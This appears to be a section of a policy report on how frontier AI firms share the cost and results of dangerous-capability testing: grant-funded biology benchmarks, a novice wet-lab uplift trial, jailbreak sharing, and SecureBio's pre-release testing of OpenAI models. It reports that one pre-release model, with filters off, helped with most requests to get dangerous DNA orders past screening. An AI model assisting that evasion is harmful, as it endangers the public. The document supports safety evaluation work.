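The fund's most widely used product is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio built the test's 322 questions with the fund's support and makes them available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that the test cost about $0.4 million. Anthropic has published a chart of Claude's progress on the test, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that it was among the three most common benchmarks in developers' model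 cards.

The grant to SecureBio let firms share the cost of building a test. If six firms had each paid the same price for their own version, they would have spent $2.4 million in total. But the grant couldn't determine how OpenAI or Google would run the questions, and Reed and colleagues found that both used an easier format than Anthropic did.

The taxonomies can't have prompted the test. The fund began its first round of grants in April 2024, eight months before the Forum published the taxonomies, and SecureBio had finished the work before the fund awarded the second round.

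The fund also paid Nemesys Insights to develop about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Ackerman and colleagues quoted the Forum's definition of a benchmark in this project. Because the Forum helped support the work, their citation is weaker evidence of outside interest in the taxonomy than one from an independent project would be. In December 2025 the prompts were still awaiting a review of whether releasing them would be dangerous.

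Six of the 11 projects in the second round clearly concern tests in biology or cybersecurity:

- Faculty AI is automating red-teaming for biological risks.
- FutureHouse is building benchmarks for experiments that AI designs.
- SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.
- Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.
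- Nemesys Insights is preparing an "ICS" benchmark and a study of human uplift. ICS probably means industrial control systems, which run equipment such as power stations.
- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cyber risks of agents that can operate a computer.

The Morgan State project and probably the Nemesys one use controlled trials, which the firms have mostly neglected in cybersecurity. Meta was the only member with such a trial in the Forum's appendix. The fund may therefore have filled a gap that the promised map would have shown. It chose the projects without the cybersecurity taxonomy, which the Forum published after awarding the grants. The biology taxonomy could have had some influence. It appeared a month after the fund announced its call for proposals in November 2024, but the call stayed open until January 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's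 *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum's announcement of the winners doesn't mention either taxonomy.

### A laboratory trial with three firms' models

The trial with 153 novices is the clearest case of pooling, although the firms didn't pay for all of it. Hong and colleagues had grants for it from the Forum, the Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. The six firms' fees fund the Forum, so all six probably contributed indirectly. METR puts the total cost at $1.9 million, nearly two-thirds of the Forum's operating revenue for the 2025 financial year.

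Active Site, a research non-profit, organised the trial. Staff from all six member firms helped design and run it. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised their release.

Participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers gave them objectives but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. One group could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models had no safety classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous requests). The organisers blocked AI for the other group, including search engine summaries. Scientists judged the samples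 without knowing which group had produced them.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
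| All three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 5% | 7% |

The models helped most with growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner, and the difference in success rates was statistically significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

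The result surprised people who study these risks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the group with AI and 12 per cent of the other group would complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the result and saw one another's forecasts.

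Besides its low statistical power, the trial had other limits on what a firm could conclude from it. Participants didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. Forty per cent of participants with AI never uploaded an image, so they may have missed some of the help the models could give. The trial used models from mid-2025 and provides no evidence about experts.

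Participants could switch freely between the three firms' models, so the main result measures the help available from all of them together. OpenAI couldn't tell from it how much its own models had contributed. Separate groups for each firm's models would have shown that, but would have needed many more people.

Hong and colleagues refer to the Forum's brief on thresholds when they discuss the lack of agreement on what counts as meaningful uplift. They don't cite the biology taxonomy, though the Forum contributed money to their trial.

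METR suggests running trials like this about twice a year, to check the cheaper tests that firms run on every model. A trial can't be part of each release, because firms often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. Four leading models came out while this trial was under way. METR thinks AI companies could pool money to pay for the trials. At the same price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, or about $630,000 for each member firm if all six split it equally.

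That is affordable for companies of this size, and the trial cost less than LAB-Bench, which METR puts at $2.9 million. But LAB-Bench is much cheaper to repeat, so the comparison somewhat understates the trial's relative cost. METR replies that models overtake experts on most benchmarks within months, after which the benchmarks are much less useful for ruling out danger. It considers finding good staff a bigger obstacle than money, since this trial occupied four people for more than a year.

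The proposal also assumes that a firm can correct a mistake after release. If a trial reveals a danger, a firm can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### What the firms share directly

The firms began sharing information before they signed their agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum notified researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published threat reports, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

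The agreement is voluntary, and test results are not one of its three categories of information. A firm could still share a result as information about a dangerous capability, since it would normally discover the capability through a test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, such as collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It didn't mention test scores or full evaluation reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the firms see one another's results.

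The update does mention "evaluation datasets" for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The Forum used the agreement to develop resources on these prompts, including the datasets and guidance on how models should respond. Such a dataset could test whether a model refuses the right requests, and it would become a shared safeguard evaluation if several firms used it. The Forum hasn't said which firms use the datasets. It promised to publish more about them later in 2026, but its list of publications, which runs to the end of July, has no entry devoted to them.

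The agreement also limits what a firm may do with information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. One is to inform evaluations, including automated benchmarks and red-team exercises. Google could therefore build a test around a weakness that OpenAI had found and shared, but the agreement doesn't oblige OpenAI to share it.

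Most of what the firms are known to share directly concerns safeguards. Besides the jailbreaks and the prompts, they share the Forum's new scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which security experts from member companies helped write. Representatives of every member except Meta praised the scale in the Forum's announcement, and the Forum is taking public comments on it until 21 December 2026. Sharing safeguard work makes sense because a jailbreak that works on one firm's model may work on another's, so every firm gains from hearing about it. Firms gain less from hearing each other's test scores.

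The taxonomies have no obvious role in this exchange, since the agreement has its own categories.

### One evaluator for several firms

An outside evaluator can give several firms' models the same test under the same conditions, which the firms have not managed by themselves. SecureBio did this when it assessed GPT-6.2 Astra. It got access to the model on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, and received updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model.

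The early findings led OpenAI to change the model. In one test, SecureBio asks a model to help get dangerous DNA orders past the companies that screen them. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent of these requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused them all. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, but this could still have taught a user a method that works on the dangerous one.

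After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the filters. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness would have mattered mainly if someone got around the filters or had approval to use the model without them. SecureBio could tell that the low refusal rate was a decline because it had given earlier models the same test.

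An evaluator can compare a model with its rivals more easily than a developer can. It needs a developer's cooperation only for the unreleased model, since it can test released models as an ordinary customer. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it compared the model with leading models from other developers. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90 per cent.

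An evaluator that serves competing firms also has to keep its questions from them. SecureBio doesn't give firms the answers to its private tests, and it reports only overall scores so that a developer can't train a model to pass particular tasks. It also keeps some tasks that nobody outside SecureBio sees. If a model does much better on the other tasks, some of those questions may have leaked. These precautions avoid much of the risk of leaks that comes with giving six firms a copy of the test.

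SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments for free. It discloses the arrangement in its public reports and refuses payment that depends on the result. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from a report but can't have unfavourable findings removed. These rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't eliminate it, because a company that dislikes a report can hire a different assessor next time.

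Time is a more practical limit. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time to test rigorously. SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5 and 18 days from first access to final report with GPT-6.2 Astra. Those periods were long enough for benchmarks and some expert questioning, but a laboratory trial would have taken months.

SecureBio's work supplemented OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2. Apart from a link to the general brief, it didn't depend on the Forum's classification. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' conduct that it helped write as a member of a separate body, the AI Evaluator Forum.

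### Government tests and the Forum's advice on outsiders

Governments can also test several firms' models at public expense. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The companies provided access, and the institutes published their findings. The biology taxonomy can't have shaped the work on o1, because its appendix lists the institutes' report.

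Governments now pay for some of the tests that the firms use. SecureBio won a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and will adapt existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, for the European Commission. Developers and philanthropies paid for that test through the AI Safety Fund, so regulators will benefit from their pooled money.

The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments describes three ways in which outsiders can help a developer:

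- **Confirmation.** They check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining how it reasoned from the results to a decision about safety.
- **Robustness.** They test the model with methods of their own, including attacks on its safeguards.
- **Supplementation.** They supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra mainly tested robustness. Confirmation would better suit divided testing, because a firm would want to know that a rival's test was sound before relying on it. One trusted reviewer could examine the test for all six firms.

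The Forum describes each developer engaging outside assessors for its own models, when and in as much depth as suits the developer. It says these assessments complement internal testing without replacing it, and it doesn't suggest that developers pool their testing or hand it over to outsiders. It also reports that few organisations can do this work and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. More than seven months after publishing its first taxonomies, the Forum still listed shared benchmarks and a reliable way of paying assessors as work to be done.

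### The planned Standards Authority

The self-regulatory body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may have more authority over testing than the Forum has. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had originally wanted federal oversight, according to Stan, but a draft White House order to provide it didn't win enough support within the administration. The body's tentative name was "Standards Authority for Frontier AI", and the working group was considering candidates for chief executive.

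The new body would set standards for testing and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The Forum publishes advice on testing and incident reporting but doesn't certify anyone, although its August 2025 report called for a way to accredit assessors. Certification could make shared testing easier, because firms that recognised the same auditor would have less need to check its methods separately. A detailed testing standard could specify the question format and number of attempts for a benchmark, which the Forum's taxonomies leave open.

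The body's effectiveness would depend on its enforcement powers, which the companies haven't announced. It would be modeled on FINRA, which has legal backing that the plan lacks. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are not among the reported founders, so even a strict common test might cover only half of the Forum's members.
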